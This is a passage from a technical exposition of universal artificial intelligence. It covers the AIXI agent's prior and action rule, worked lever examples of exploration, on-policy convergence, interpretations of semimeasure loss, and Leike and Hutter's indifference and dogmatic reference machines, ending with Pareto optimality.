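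Sterkenburg also asks what the simplicity of short programs contributes, since convergence needs only dominance, which any positive weights provide. Two arbitrary sets of positive weights each give a finite bound for every μ, but the difference between their bounds can grow without limit across different μ. When the weights come from two reference machines, the invariance theorem limits this difference by a single constant for all μ. This makes a universal prior less arbitrary than an ordinary Bayesian one, provided that the constant is small. But the constant depends on the length of a compiler between the machines, which can only be judged short relative to a machine already chosen. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a most natural machine, but reliability is not one of them, because all Solomonoff priors share it.

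The sceptical reading is right about any single forecast, because the choice of reference machine can determine the answer. The defence holds for someone who fixes the machine in advance, computes the prior exactly, and cares about total error over a sequence much longer than the compiler.

This holds because the predictor is passive. The error bound averages over the sequences that μ generates, and μ does not depend on anyone's predictions, so two predictors with different priors receive the same symbols. The one that expected a 1 after 1,000 zeros still receives a zero at step 1,001 and has to drop the mistaken hypothesis. Two agents with different priors, however, may act differently and therefore see different data.

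## How the prior weights environments and chooses actions

An agent has to compare actions before it takes any of them, so it needs a probability for each possible continuation under each course of action, whereas a sequence predictor needs only one for each continuation. The agent's hypotheses are therefore programs that read actions and write observations and rewards. The prior over these programs has almost the same form as the prior over sequences, but the agent's choices determine which hypotheses the data can test.

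### Programs that read actions

The observation and reward of one step together make up a percept, eₜ = (oₜ, rₜ). An environment ν gives a probability

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

to every sequence of percepts, for every sequence of actions. The double bar marks the actions as an input, which ν does not predict. To describe an environment, the function must satisfy, for every history and every next action aₜ₊₁,

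sum over eₜ₊₁ of ν(e₁…eₜ₊₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₊₁) ≤ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Hutter calls such a function a chronological conditional semimeasure. It is a semimeasure because the two sides need not be equal, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than one. It is chronological because the new action does not appear on the right-hand side, so percepts cannot depend on later actions. For example, where a roulette wheel stops cannot depend on the next round's bets.

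Leike prefers the word "contextual" to "conditional" because the function does not come from a joint distribution over actions and percepts. For example, an environment that always returns the same percept gives that percept probability 1 after action A and probability 1 after action B. These probabilities add up to 2, so they cannot be parts of a single distribution.

The probability of the next percept eₜ after history h and action aₜ, written ν(eₜ | h, aₜ), is the value of ν for the history through eₜ divided by its value for h. A program that approximates both values from below doesn't necessarily approximate their ratio from below, because a rising estimate of the denominator can lower the ratio.

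The reference machine needs a second input for the actions, and it may read only the first t of them before it writes percept t. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) describes one such machine, which receives one action at a time, may then emit a percept, and takes its random bits from a separate endless tape. With the random bits on the program tape, as for sequences, the prior is

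ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p that print e₁…eₜ when they read a₁…aₜ.

The construction with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) also works for a list of all lower semicomputable environments. Dominance now holds separately for every sequence of actions.

The posterior weights w(ν | h) follow from Bayes' rule. The calculation uses only the probabilities of percepts, so choosing an action is not evidence for or against any environment, although its result may be. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs inconsistent with the history. If two environments assign the same percept probabilities for every action the agent has taken, the ratio of their weights stays the same, even if they differ on actions it has not taken.

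### The action rule

AIXI takes the action with the highest value under ξ, assuming that its later actions will be the best ones too. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy reaches under ξ after a history h that ends just before step t. Then

V*(h) = max over a of [sum over e of ξ(e | h, a) × (γₜr + Γₜ₊₁V*(hae)) / Γₜ],

where r is the reward in percept e, and hae is the history h extended by a and e. AIXI chooses an action a that attains the maximum. With geometric discounting at 0.9, the term that the probability multiplies is 0.1r + 0.9V*(hae).

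Substituting the formula into itself gives alternating maximums and sums up to the horizon. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares this with minimax search in games and points out that the maximums and sums must be in chronological order. Suppose any first action lights a lamp, red or green with equal probability, and the agent then earns a reward of 1 by pressing the button of the same colour. Because the maximum over buttons is inside the sum over colours, the agent plans to look at the lamp first and expects to earn the reward. If the maximum were outside the sum, the agent would have to pick a button in advance and would earn the reward only half the time.

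The calculation is enormous even when ξ is given. At a discount factor of 0.9, the next 29 steps account for about 95% of the value. With only two actions and two percepts, there are 4^29, or about 3 × 10^17, histories of that length.

Each step's discount weight stays fixed, so if the agent reaches history h and plans again with its updated weights on environments, the actions its original plan prescribed after h are still optimal. Two actions can tie for optimal, and the agent may break the tie in any way.

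The same rule works for any countable class of environments with positive weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the resulting agent AIXI for any such class, while Leike uses the name only for the agent with the universal class and weights 2^(−K(ν)).

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) called the theory "parameterless" and argued that it describes the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the narrower claim that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. This optimality holds by construction for every set of weights. The formula for V* has two free parameters, the discount function and the choice of machine that defines ξ.

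### Two levers

For any fixed policy π, value under the mixture is linear in the current weights:

V(π, ξ, h) = sum over ν of w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h).

This holds because, for a fixed π, the mixture's probability for each history is the weighted sum of its probabilities under the separate environments. Conditioning on h turns the prior weights into posterior weights, and the expectation of a sum of rewards is linear in the probabilities.

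The highest achievable value, V*(h), is at most the weighted average of the highest values in the separate environments. It can be lower, and so is not linear in this way, because the agent has to choose one policy for all the environments before it knows which one it is in.

An invented example with two levers shows what the weights do. Lever A always pays 0.3. Lever B always pays 0.9 in environment one and always pays 0 in environment two. Nothing else differs, and neither environment contains a trap. The program for environment two is d bits shorter, so its weight is 2^d times as large. Leaving all other environments aside and scaling the two weights to add up to 1, environment one has the weight

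p = 1/(1 + 2^d).

Pulling A forever has value 0.3. Now suppose the agent pulls B once and then stays with the better lever. In environment one it earns 0.9 at every step. In environment two it earns 0 once and 0.3 from then on, which has value 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 at a discount of 0.9. By linearity, trying B is worth

0.9p + 0.27(1 − p) = 0.27 + 0.63p.

This exceeds 0.3 if p is greater than 1/21, which means that 2^d must be less than 20.

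| d | Weight p of environment one | Value of trying B | First pull | Value earned in environment one | Value earned in environment two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.585 | B | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.396 | B | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 0.307 | B | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 0.289 | A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1/65 | 0.280 | A | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At d = 4, the agent pulls B even though it puts the odds at 16 to 1 that B gives no reward. A Bayesian agent explores whenever the expected gain from the information makes up for the reward it expects to lose by exploring, without needing a separate exploration rule, and Leike warns against thinking of it as an agent that only exploits what it knows.

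At d = 5, the agent pulls A. Both environments assign probability 1 to the resulting reward of 0.3, so p stays at 1/33. The agent then faces the same comparison again, so it keeps pulling A and never tries B.

The two agents differ by one bit of program length, which a slightly different reference machine could supply. For a sequence predictor, an extra bit in the complexity of the true environment raises the bound on total squared error over the whole future by 0.69. But if environment one is the true one, the extra bit reduces this agent's reward by 0.6 at every step forever.

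A more patient agent will try B at a larger d. For a general discount γ, the condition for trying B becomes 2^d < 2/(1 − γ). The largest d at which the agent still tries B is 4 for γ = 0.9, 7 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.999. Doubling 1/(1 − γ) makes up for only one more bit. If the program for environment one needed a 100-bit compiler, so that d were 100, the agent would try B only if 1/(1 − γ) were above 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29 steps. The same 100 bits add 69 to the predictor's error bound.

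In a full universal mixture, pulling A gives some information about B, because some environments link the two levers. For example, B might give a high reward whenever A gives exactly 0.3. Evidence about A can raise the weight of such environments relative to others that predict A badly. But each such environment has a counterpart that gives the same rewards for A and none for B, and pulling A never changes the ratio of their weights.

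### What the agent learns about its own policy

The agent at d = 5 is badly wrong about lever B if environment one is true. It puts the value of trying B at 0.289, and the correct figure is 0.9. About its own policy it is exactly right, since it expects 0.3 and gets 0.3. Leike proves that accuracy of this kind always comes in the end. For every policy π and every true environment μ in the class,

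V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

as the history h grows, with probability 1 when π acts in μ. This is on-policy value convergence.

The proof starts by multiplying both sides of the dominance inequality by the probabilities that π gives to its own actions. As a result, the mixture and π together give every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ and π give it. By a theorem on merging opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, the total variation distance between the two distributions over the entire future then goes to zero as the history grows. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. The discounted sum of rewards, scaled by the remaining weight, lies between 0 and 1, so its expectations under the two distributions differ by at most this distance.

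Because the conclusion covers the whole future at once, it holds for any discount function, even one whose horizon keeps growing. Under a weaker form of merging, where predictions converge only over a fixed number of future steps, Leike's proof requires a bounded effective horizon.

This is the nearest equivalent, for an acting agent, of the guarantee for sequence prediction. It holds for every reference machine, because the proof's only assumption about the prior is that w(μ) is positive. Leike derives the same convergence without a mixture, for a predictor that keeps only one environment at a time. That environment is the one that minimizes K(ν) − log ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), the number of bits needed to describe the environment and then encode the percepts using it.

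The theorem compares two values of the same policy, so V(π, μ, h) may stay far below the best value achievable in μ, as it does at d = 5.

Suppose one reference machine makes d equal to 4 and another makes it 5. The agents that use them both satisfy the theorem in environment one. The first learns that its policy is worth 0.9, and the second learns that its policy is worth 0.3. Both estimates are correct, but they never converge to each other because they evaluate different policies. Reference machines designed to exploit this gap can make an agent do much worse. An agent that took every action often enough would be on-policy with respect to every policy, and remedies that force exploration are based on this idea.

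### Programs that stop responding

Some programs in the class never return a percept, which leaves some probability missing. The action rule above adds nothing for this missing probability, so it counts as a future without reward.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. An agent that receives no further percept takes no further action, because a policy needs a complete history as its input. They prove that replacing the missing probability with a move into an inescapable state where the reward is always 0 does not change any policy's value.

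Because of this zero, subtracting a constant from every reward can change the agent's behaviour. If all probabilities added up to 1, the subtraction would lower the value of all policies equally and change no decision. But suppose lever A gives a reward of 0.3 and a third lever, C, ends all percepts. The agent prefers A, which is worth 0.3, to C, which is worth 0. After subtracting 1 from every reward, A is worth −0.7 and C is still worth 0, so the agent pulls C. Martin and colleagues prove in general that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and some other action has a positive value, and seeks death when rewards are negative.

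For AIXI, which has to learn its environment, they report that the estimated probability of death on the path it actually follows goes to zero, whatever the true probability is. This happens because each percept it receives is evidence for environments that were likely to produce one. But as with the levers, the agent's estimate can stay high for actions it avoids, so it learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

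In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops may have nothing more to predict. They propose to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. The mixture then represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, each of which distributes the missing probability differently over the possible continuations. The agent ranks policies by their lowest expected value over this set. The Choquet integral, a formula from the theory of imprecise probability, computes this worst case.

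If 0 is the smallest possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the two readings give the same values. Otherwise they can lead to different choices. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 has value 1. Under the death reading, always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Under the ignorance reading, the worst continuation after a stop gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because 1 is the smallest reward in this example. That adds 2/3, so always choosing action 2 has value 4/3 and the agent chooses it.

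Reading the gap as ignorance also keeps a shift in the rewards from changing how policies rank, because subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount. For suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the resulting values from below, which it generally cannot do under the death reading if rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify expecting the worst.

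Another option is to rescale the probabilities of the next percept so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff did for sequences. In effect, this ignores any program that makes no prediction. Suppose that in the two-lever example environment two stops responding when the agent pulls B, instead of giving a reward of 0. Under the death reading, trying B is now worth only 0.9p, since the agent can't go back to A, and it tries B only at d = 0, with a tie at d = 1. The ignorance reading gives the same result if 0 is a possible reward. After rescaling, only environment one predicts anything after B, so B is worth 0.9 and the agent pulls it at every d, even at d = 20, where environment two has a million times the weight.

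*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* avoids the question by admitting only environments that almost surely return a percept after every action. However, as with sequences, no program can list exactly the environments that qualify. A mixture that can be approximated from below has to include programs that may fail to return a percept. The probability missing after each action then depends on which of these programs are short on the reference machine.

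### One prior over actions and percepts

All of this assumes that the agent is separate from its environment, which does not describe a robot well. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to give up this assumption. They drop the double bar and apply the ordinary sequence prior to the complete record a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if a program had produced the actions too. They use the name "joint AIXI" for the agent that plans with this prior.

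A joint hypothesis now gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well. The agent evaluates each action it considers using weights already updated on that action, so it treats its own choice as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

In the two-lever example, take d = 5 and suppose the hypothesis in which B pays also predicts that the agent pulls B with probability 0.9, while the other hypothesis predicts this with probability 0.1. The prior odds for the first hypothesis are 1 to 32. When the agent considers pulling B, the odds rise to 9 to 32, p rises from 1/33 to 9/41, and the value of trying B rises from 0.289 to 0.41. The agent therefore pulls B, although nothing about the levers has changed. Pulling A would have lowered the odds to 1 to 288, even though both hypotheses predict the same reward from A. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, because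 it ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be. AIXI's usual rule is the causal version, which counts only what an action brings about.

The joint prior can also fail to learn very simple environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider one in which the percept always copies the action. AIXI's own mixture contains this environment with some positive weight, so by dominance it gives the correct percepts at least that much probability for any sequence of actions, and its predictions converge. They prove that under the joint prior, for some action sequences, the product of the conditional probabilities of the correct percepts falls to zero. The proof adapts an earlier result about predicting every second bit of a sequence when an adversary chooses the other bits. No program can generate such an action sequence, but the case can still matter for AIXI because no program can compute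 AIXI's actions either, so the full record of actions and percepts need not come from any hypothesis in the class.

Rescaling the joint prior so that its probabilities sum to one fixes the failure for all deterministic environments in the class, but it is not known whether this also works for random ones. It is also not known whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the harmful sequences, since the proof lets an adversary pick the actions. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by removing its predictions about actions, and updates the weights on percepts alone. The resulting mixture dominates both the joint prior's predictions of percepts and AIXI's usual ξ.

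In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) regard the link between actions and beliefs as an advantage. Their agents have a prior over "universes", each containing the agent and its surroundings. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two identical copies of such an agent play this game, each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, and cooperate. Nobody has to add this kind of link under a universal prior, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents.

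To ensure that predictions converge, Meulemans and colleagues enlarge the class of hypotheses until it contains the true universe, including the agent. They use reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that the programs can consult, which allow the class to include environments containing other agents of the same kind. The agent's prior can then represent its own actions, and the adversarial argument against joint AIXI does not apply.

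## Reference machines that make the agent fail

In the two-lever task, one bit of program length decided whether the agent ever tried the better lever, even though nobody had designed the machine to make it fail. In 2015, Leike and Hutter deliberately constructed two machines that make the agent fail, though each gives every environment in the class a positive weight. On the first, an agent with a finite lifetime expects the same reward from every action. On the second, the agent follows whatever computable policy the designer picked, as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from that policy.

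### Scrambled actions

The first machine, U′, produces the indifference prior. The construction assumes an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps, so its discount weights are zero after step m. U′ first reads m bits, s₁ to sₘ, and then runs U on the rest of its program. When U reads an action aₜ, U′ supplies aₜ if sₜ is 0 and the opposite action if sₜ is 1. After step m, it passes actions on unchanged. If the program begins with m zeros, U′ behaves exactly like U on the rest, so U′ is universal.

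On random input the m bits are fair coin tosses, and each string s has probability 2^(−m). Write a for the sequence of the agent's first m actions, and a ⊕ s for the same sequence after the flips. Then

ξ′(e₁…eₘ ‖ a) = sum over all s of 2^(−m) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a ⊕ s).

For a fixed a, as s runs through all 2^m strings, a ⊕ s equals each of the 2^m action sequences exactly once. The sum is therefore the average of ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ b) over all action sequences b, which does not depend on a. Percepts include rewards, so the agent's actions cannot change the rewards it expects during its lifetime. Every policy then has the same value and is optimal, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

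The lever example shows why learning does not help. Suppose the agent is sure that the program behind U′ gives a reward of 0.3 for lever A and 0.9 for lever B. Whichever lever it pulls, the machine passes on A or B with equal probability, so the expected reward is 0.6. If the agent pulls A and receives 0.9, it can infer that the first bit was a 1, but only after that bit has been used. The second bit comes from a separate coin toss, so on the next step both levers again have an expected reward of 0.6.

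If there are more than two actions, the machine arranges them in a circle and shifts each one by a random number of places. The proof stays the same.

The machine has to be built for a particular m. Leike and Hutter point out that if the agent continues past the m scrambled steps, its later actions affect its rewards again and the theorem no longer applies. Even if the agent has no last step, most of its discounted reward can still be beyond its control. With a discount factor of 0.9 and m = 29, the first 29 rewards do not depend on its actions, and at the start the values of any two policies under ξ′ differ by less than 0.05.

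### Zero reward after a deviation

The second machine produces the dogmatic prior, whose effect may never end. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π that picks one definite action after every history, any universal mixture ξ, and a small number ε above 0. They then define an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν returns percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent deviates, ν returns reward 0 forever, which they call hell. A program can compare each action with π's choice and approximate ξ from below, so ν belongs to the class.

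They then mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

By the lemma on mixing, ξ′ is a universal mixture, and some universal machine generates it. The proof that π's action is now optimal has three parts.

The first part concerns the weights. Let h be a history in which the agent has always followed π. Then ν(h) = ξ(h), so ξ′(h) = ½(1 + ε) × ξ(h), and Bayes' rule gives

weight of ν after h = ½ν(h)/ξ′(h) = 1/(1 + ε),

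weight of ξ after h = (ε/2)ξ(h)/ξ′(h) = ε/(1 + ε).

The probability of the history cancels out, so the two weights stay the same from before the first percept onward, whatever the agent perceives. They differ from the ½ and ε/2 in the definition only because the original weights add up to less than 1 and Bayes' rule scales them up.

Second, ν and ξ predict the same rewards as long as the agent keeps following π, so the value of π under the new mixture is also V(π, ξ, h).

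The third part is the value of deviating. If the agent takes any other action, ν contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most its weight, since no value exceeds 1. The value of deviating is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

So whenever V(π, ξ, h) > ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. After the agent takes it, the history still agrees with π, so the same comparison applies at the next step.

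The example with the blue and red buttons works the same way on a small scale. If blue always gives reward ε, the agent never presses red once the environment with the trap has more than 1/ε times the weight of the other one. The general construction is stronger because ν copies the whole mixture, so the agent can learn everything about the world that following π reveals without getting any evidence against ν.

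Making the agent more patient does not help either. In the two-lever task, a more patient agent was willing to try B at a lower probability of success, because it would lose only one step of reward if the trial failed. Under ν, an agent that deviates loses all future reward, and the bound ε/(1 + ε) does not depend on the discount factor.

### The levers under a dogmatic prior

Let π be the policy of always pulling lever A, and let ε be 0.1. Then ν has weight 10/11 and ξ has weight 1/11. Pulling A is worth 0.3, while pulling B is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09.

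That figure assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the deviation, which is more than lever B ever pays. If ξ assigns equal probability to the two original environments, trying B is worth 0.585 under ξ, and an agent using ξ would pull it at once. Under ξ′, trying B is worth an eleventh of that, about 0.053. Even if ξ assigned probability 1 to the environment where B pays 0.9, trying B would be worth only 0.082 under ξ′. The agent using ξ′ therefore pulls A forever and, if B does pay 0.9, loses 0.6 at every step.

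A much weaker threat would have the same effect here. With the two original environments equally likely, ν needs a weight of only 0.49, because the remaining weight of 0.51 times 0.585 is just under 0.3.

The agent's decision is reasonable given its prior, since anyone who thought it ten to one that a lever would end all reward forever ought to leave that lever alone. But the prior is bad, and every agent with a bad prior makes bad decisions. The ten-to-one odds rest on no evidence, only on the headers that a designer gave to two hypotheses. A universal prior does not prevent this failure, because the agent gives the truth positive weight from the beginning, keeps doing so, and still leaves the lever alone.

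*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents for general reinforcement learning, points out that a passive learner would overcome the same bias given enough data. The acting agent does not, because ν is wrong only about what follows a deviation, and the agent never deviates, so it never sees that percept. The demonstration includes a dogmatic prior that keeps a Bayesian agent from exploring.

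### Bandits, loops and one bit in three

AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even in simple classes of problems unless one assumes more about the reference machine. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses among levers, each with its own fixed distribution of rewards, and pulling one does not affect the others. Leike and Hutter conclude that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any lever whose expected reward is above zero. Suppose one lever yields 0.05, another yields 0.95, and ε = 0.04. Under the dogmatic prior, a deviation is worth at most 0.04/1.04, or about 0.038, so the agent keeps pulling the lever that yields 0.05.

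In a Markov decision process, the agent can get stuck in any loop of states that yields some reward. A delivery robot might circle between two rooms for a small reward while a third room offers a large one. This can happen even if the building is ergodic, so that the robot could always return from the third room, because the robot's prior covers all environments in the class, including those in which entering the third room ends all reward.

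Some agents with a narrower prior are exceptions. If the mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the effective horizon grows without bound, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best achievable value. Leike stresses in his thesis that the agent's mixture must exclude all other environments; it is not enough for the true environment to be ergodic.

The result for sequence prediction is the oddest of the three, because the universal prior was designed for this task. Suppose the agent guesses each bit of a sequence and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value stays between 0.30 and 0.37, depending on how soon the next correct guess comes. Once ξ has learned this pattern, a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 makes the agent keep following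 π. The agent then gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half of them and guessing the opposite of π would get two thirds.

The agent fails even though it can learn to predict the sequence very well. It can tell from each reward whether its guess was right, and therefore what the bit was. But it may be practically certain that the next bit is a 1 and still guess 0, because under ν any guess other than π's ends all reward.

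An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this failure. Hutter had already shown in 2005 that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with a one-step horizon, and Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is so "hedonistic" that no threat of hell deters it. The agent values π only by the next reward. On a step where π is about to guess wrong, the expected reward under ξ for following π is eventually almost zero, which is below the ε in their theorem's condition. The agent therefore loses nothing by guessing the other bit. It then receives a reward of 1, which had probability zero under ν, so the weight of ν drops to zero.

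With a longer horizon, future correct guesses keep π's value above ε even on the steps where it fails. When ε = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.4 is already enough.

### Imitating any computable policy

The theorem lets a designer make AIXI imitate any computable policy. Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ for which AIXI's value at the start differs from π's by less than ε in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

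The proof only has to show that the agent follows π for one effective horizon, which is 29 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.05. But it has to show this even for an environment where π does badly.

There are only finitely many histories of that length, because the sets of actions and percepts are finite. π's expected reward under ξ is positive after each of them, so the smallest of these values is also positive. The designer sets the dogmatic prior's threshold ε′ below this minimum. The condition of the theorem then holds after every one of these histories, so the agent follows π throughout.

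The threshold may have to be very small, but program length gives a simple bound on how small. For each history h, the class contains an environment that returns the percepts in h whatever the agent does, and then gives reward 1 forever. This environment assigns h probability 1, so its weight does not fall after h, and V(π, ξ, h) is at least that weight. With two possible percepts, a program for this environment needs 29 bits to list the percepts, plus a fixed overhead. A threshold of about 2 to the power of minus the program's total length in bits is therefore low enough.

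For an agent with a finite lifetime, the policy need not be computable, because only finitely many histories matter and a program can store the policy's action for each of them in a table. Every deterministic policy is therefore the only optimal one under some universal prior, at least on the histories it can produce. This prior depends on the policy, whereas the indifference prior is a single mixture under which all policies tie.

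The imitated policy can be as poor as doing nothing, and an agent that imitates it also scores low on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence when that measure uses an ordinary reference machine.

### How long the compilers are

One could dismiss such machines as too different from any that people would use if they needed very long compilers. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the number of extra bits a compiler adds in each direction. In the table, K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U simulate itself, and "constant" means independent of m, π and ε.

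| Prior | Extra bits to run U's programs on the bad machine | Extra bits to run the bad machine's programs on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m | K(U) + K(m) + constant |
| Dogmatic | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant |

The indifference prior needs one bit for every step of the agent's life, so an agent that lives for a million steps requires a million-bit compiler. The dogmatic prior needs only 4 bits for ε = 0.1, 10 for ε = 0.001 and 20 for ε = 0.000001, as the table shows.

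The entry for the dogmatic prior does not quite fit the mixture in the 2015 proof. There, ξ has weight ε/2, and a header that gives U's programs at most that share of the random inputs must have at least log₂(2/ε) bits. For ε = 0.1 this comes to 4.3, so the header takes five bits and not four. In his thesis, Leike uses a different mixture,

ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ,

in which the weight of ξ is ε, as the table requires. The 2015 mixture leaves almost half of the available weight unused, and the missing bit comes from there. It changes nothing in the argument.

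A four-bit machine runs U only after four ones, instead of the earlier machine's ten. ξ then has weight 1/16 and ν has weight 15/16, so a deviation is worth at most 1/16.

In the thesis version, ρ is a mixture of twins, one for each environment in the class. A twin behaves like its original while the agent follows π and gives zero reward once the agent deviates. The new prior moves a fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin. While the agent follows π, no percept can shift weight between the two. The proof never treats the mixture itself as an environment, so it also covers classes that do not contain their own mixtures. Leike adds a third machine, the Gödel prior, which targets a computable variant of AIXI.

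Four bits add at most 2.8 to a sequence predictor's error bound, but they can reduce the reward of the agent with the levers by 0.6 at every step. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

The compiler in the other direction has to include a description of π, so it is long when π is elaborate. But a simple policy such as "always pull A" has a very short description, so a machine built around it can have short compilers in both directions. Leike and Hutter regard both of their machines as unnatural, but that judgement requires a standard other than universality.

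Averaging over many machines doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers priors for sequence prediction that combine the priors of many machines, with a second set of weights on the machines. If all universal machines are included, this produces the same class of priors as using single machines. The paper describes its theorem as closely related to Leike and Hutter's mixing lemma. For agents, the lemma shows that adding a dogmatic mixture to an ordinary one gives another universal mixture, but someone still has to decide how much weight the dogmatic machine gets.

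### When the agent breaks free

The construction works only if the policy π is computable and deterministic. If π were not computable, no program could detect when the agent deviates from it, and ν would fall outside the class. If π chose at random among several actions, none of them would count as a deviation, so ν could not punish the agent for taking any of them.

The agent must also keep expecting more than ε from π. This expected value is computed under ξ and may differ from the true value at first. Meulemans and colleagues instead state the condition in terms of the true environment, saying that AIXI always follows π if π's value there is not too small. On-policy convergence connects the two versions. In a deterministic environment, following π produces only one history, and at every point of it the expected value is positive and approaches the true value over time. If the true values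 stay above some positive number, the expected values also have a positive lower bound, and any ε below that bound makes the agent follow π forever. In a random environment, an early run of bad luck can push the expected value lower, but a small enough ε makes the probability that the agent ever leaves π as low as the designer likes.

The guarantee does not hold below ε, but the agent may still stay with lever A. Suppose A paid a constant 0.05 instead of 0.3, with ε still 0.1 and the two environments for lever B equally likely. Trying B would then be worth about 0.47 under ξ but only an eleventh of that, about 0.043, under ξ′, so the agent would stay with A. It would try B only if A paid less than about 0.043.

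Rare rewards are enough to keep the agent following π. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, if π earns a reward of 1 on every 23rd step and nothing in between, its value never falls below the threshold once ξ has learned the pattern. An operator who wanted to make the agent abandon π by withholding reward would have to withhold almost all of it.

If the agent deviates once, ν immediately loses its influence. Any reward above zero refutes ν. If the reward is zero, ν gains weight, but it now predicts zero reward after every possible action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent prefers. Either way, the agent then chooses as it would with ξ alone. A designer can prevent this by adding to the mixture another environment that copies ξ through the first deviation and stops all reward only at the second. The weight of that environment relative to ξ stays fixed until the agent deviates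 again.

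## Optimality and intelligence scores that depend on the prior

An agent whose dogmatic prior makes it pull the worse lever forever is still an AIXI, because it maximises expected reward under a universal mixture. Every optimality theorem about AIXI therefore applies to it. Hutter wrote in his 2005 book on the theory, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", but the theorems behind that expectation are much weaker than the phrase suggests.

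Leike considers eight possible meanings of "optimal". No agent can meet the most demanding ones. An agent can't earn a reward of 1 at every step in an environment that doesn't provide it, and it can't act optimally in the true environment from the first step without knowing which environment that is. Hutter's theorems use weaker standards, which compare policies across the whole class of environments. V(π, ν) denotes the value of policy π in environment ν before any history.

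### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that a policy that is optimal for a mixture is always Pareto optimal, "with no conditions at all imposed on" the class. The weighted average of a policy's values across the class is its value under the mixture ξ, which AIXI maximizes. Because every weight is positive, a policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average, which is impossible.

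In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality excludes some policies. Suppose the class contains only the two lever environments, where A always gives a reward of 0.3, and B gives 0.9 in environment one and 0 in environment two. A policy that always pulls B has value 0.9 in environment one and 0 in environment two. A policy that tries B once and then keeps to the better lever has values 0.9 and 0.27, so the policy that always pulls B is not Pareto optimal.

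The full class also contains an environment in which the first pull of B gives no reward, after which a second pull of B gives reward 1 forever and a switch to A gives reward 0 forever. Here the stubborn policy has value 0.9 and the sensible policy has value 0, so the sensible policy no longer does at least as well as the stubborn one in every environment.

Leike and Hutter prove that if another policy does better than a policy π in some environment, there is also an environment where π does better, which they call a "buddy environment". The two policies must act differently at some point that matters for reward, so there is a history h that both can produce, after which π takes some action α and the other policy takes a different one. The buddy environment returns the percepts in h whatever the agent does. If the next action is α, it then gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise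 it gives 0 at every step. Both policies earn the same rewards during h. If they first differ at step k, π's value is higher by Γₖ/Γ₁, the share of discount weight from step k on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a first difference at step 5, this is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Therefore, no policy can do at least as well as π in every environment and better in one.

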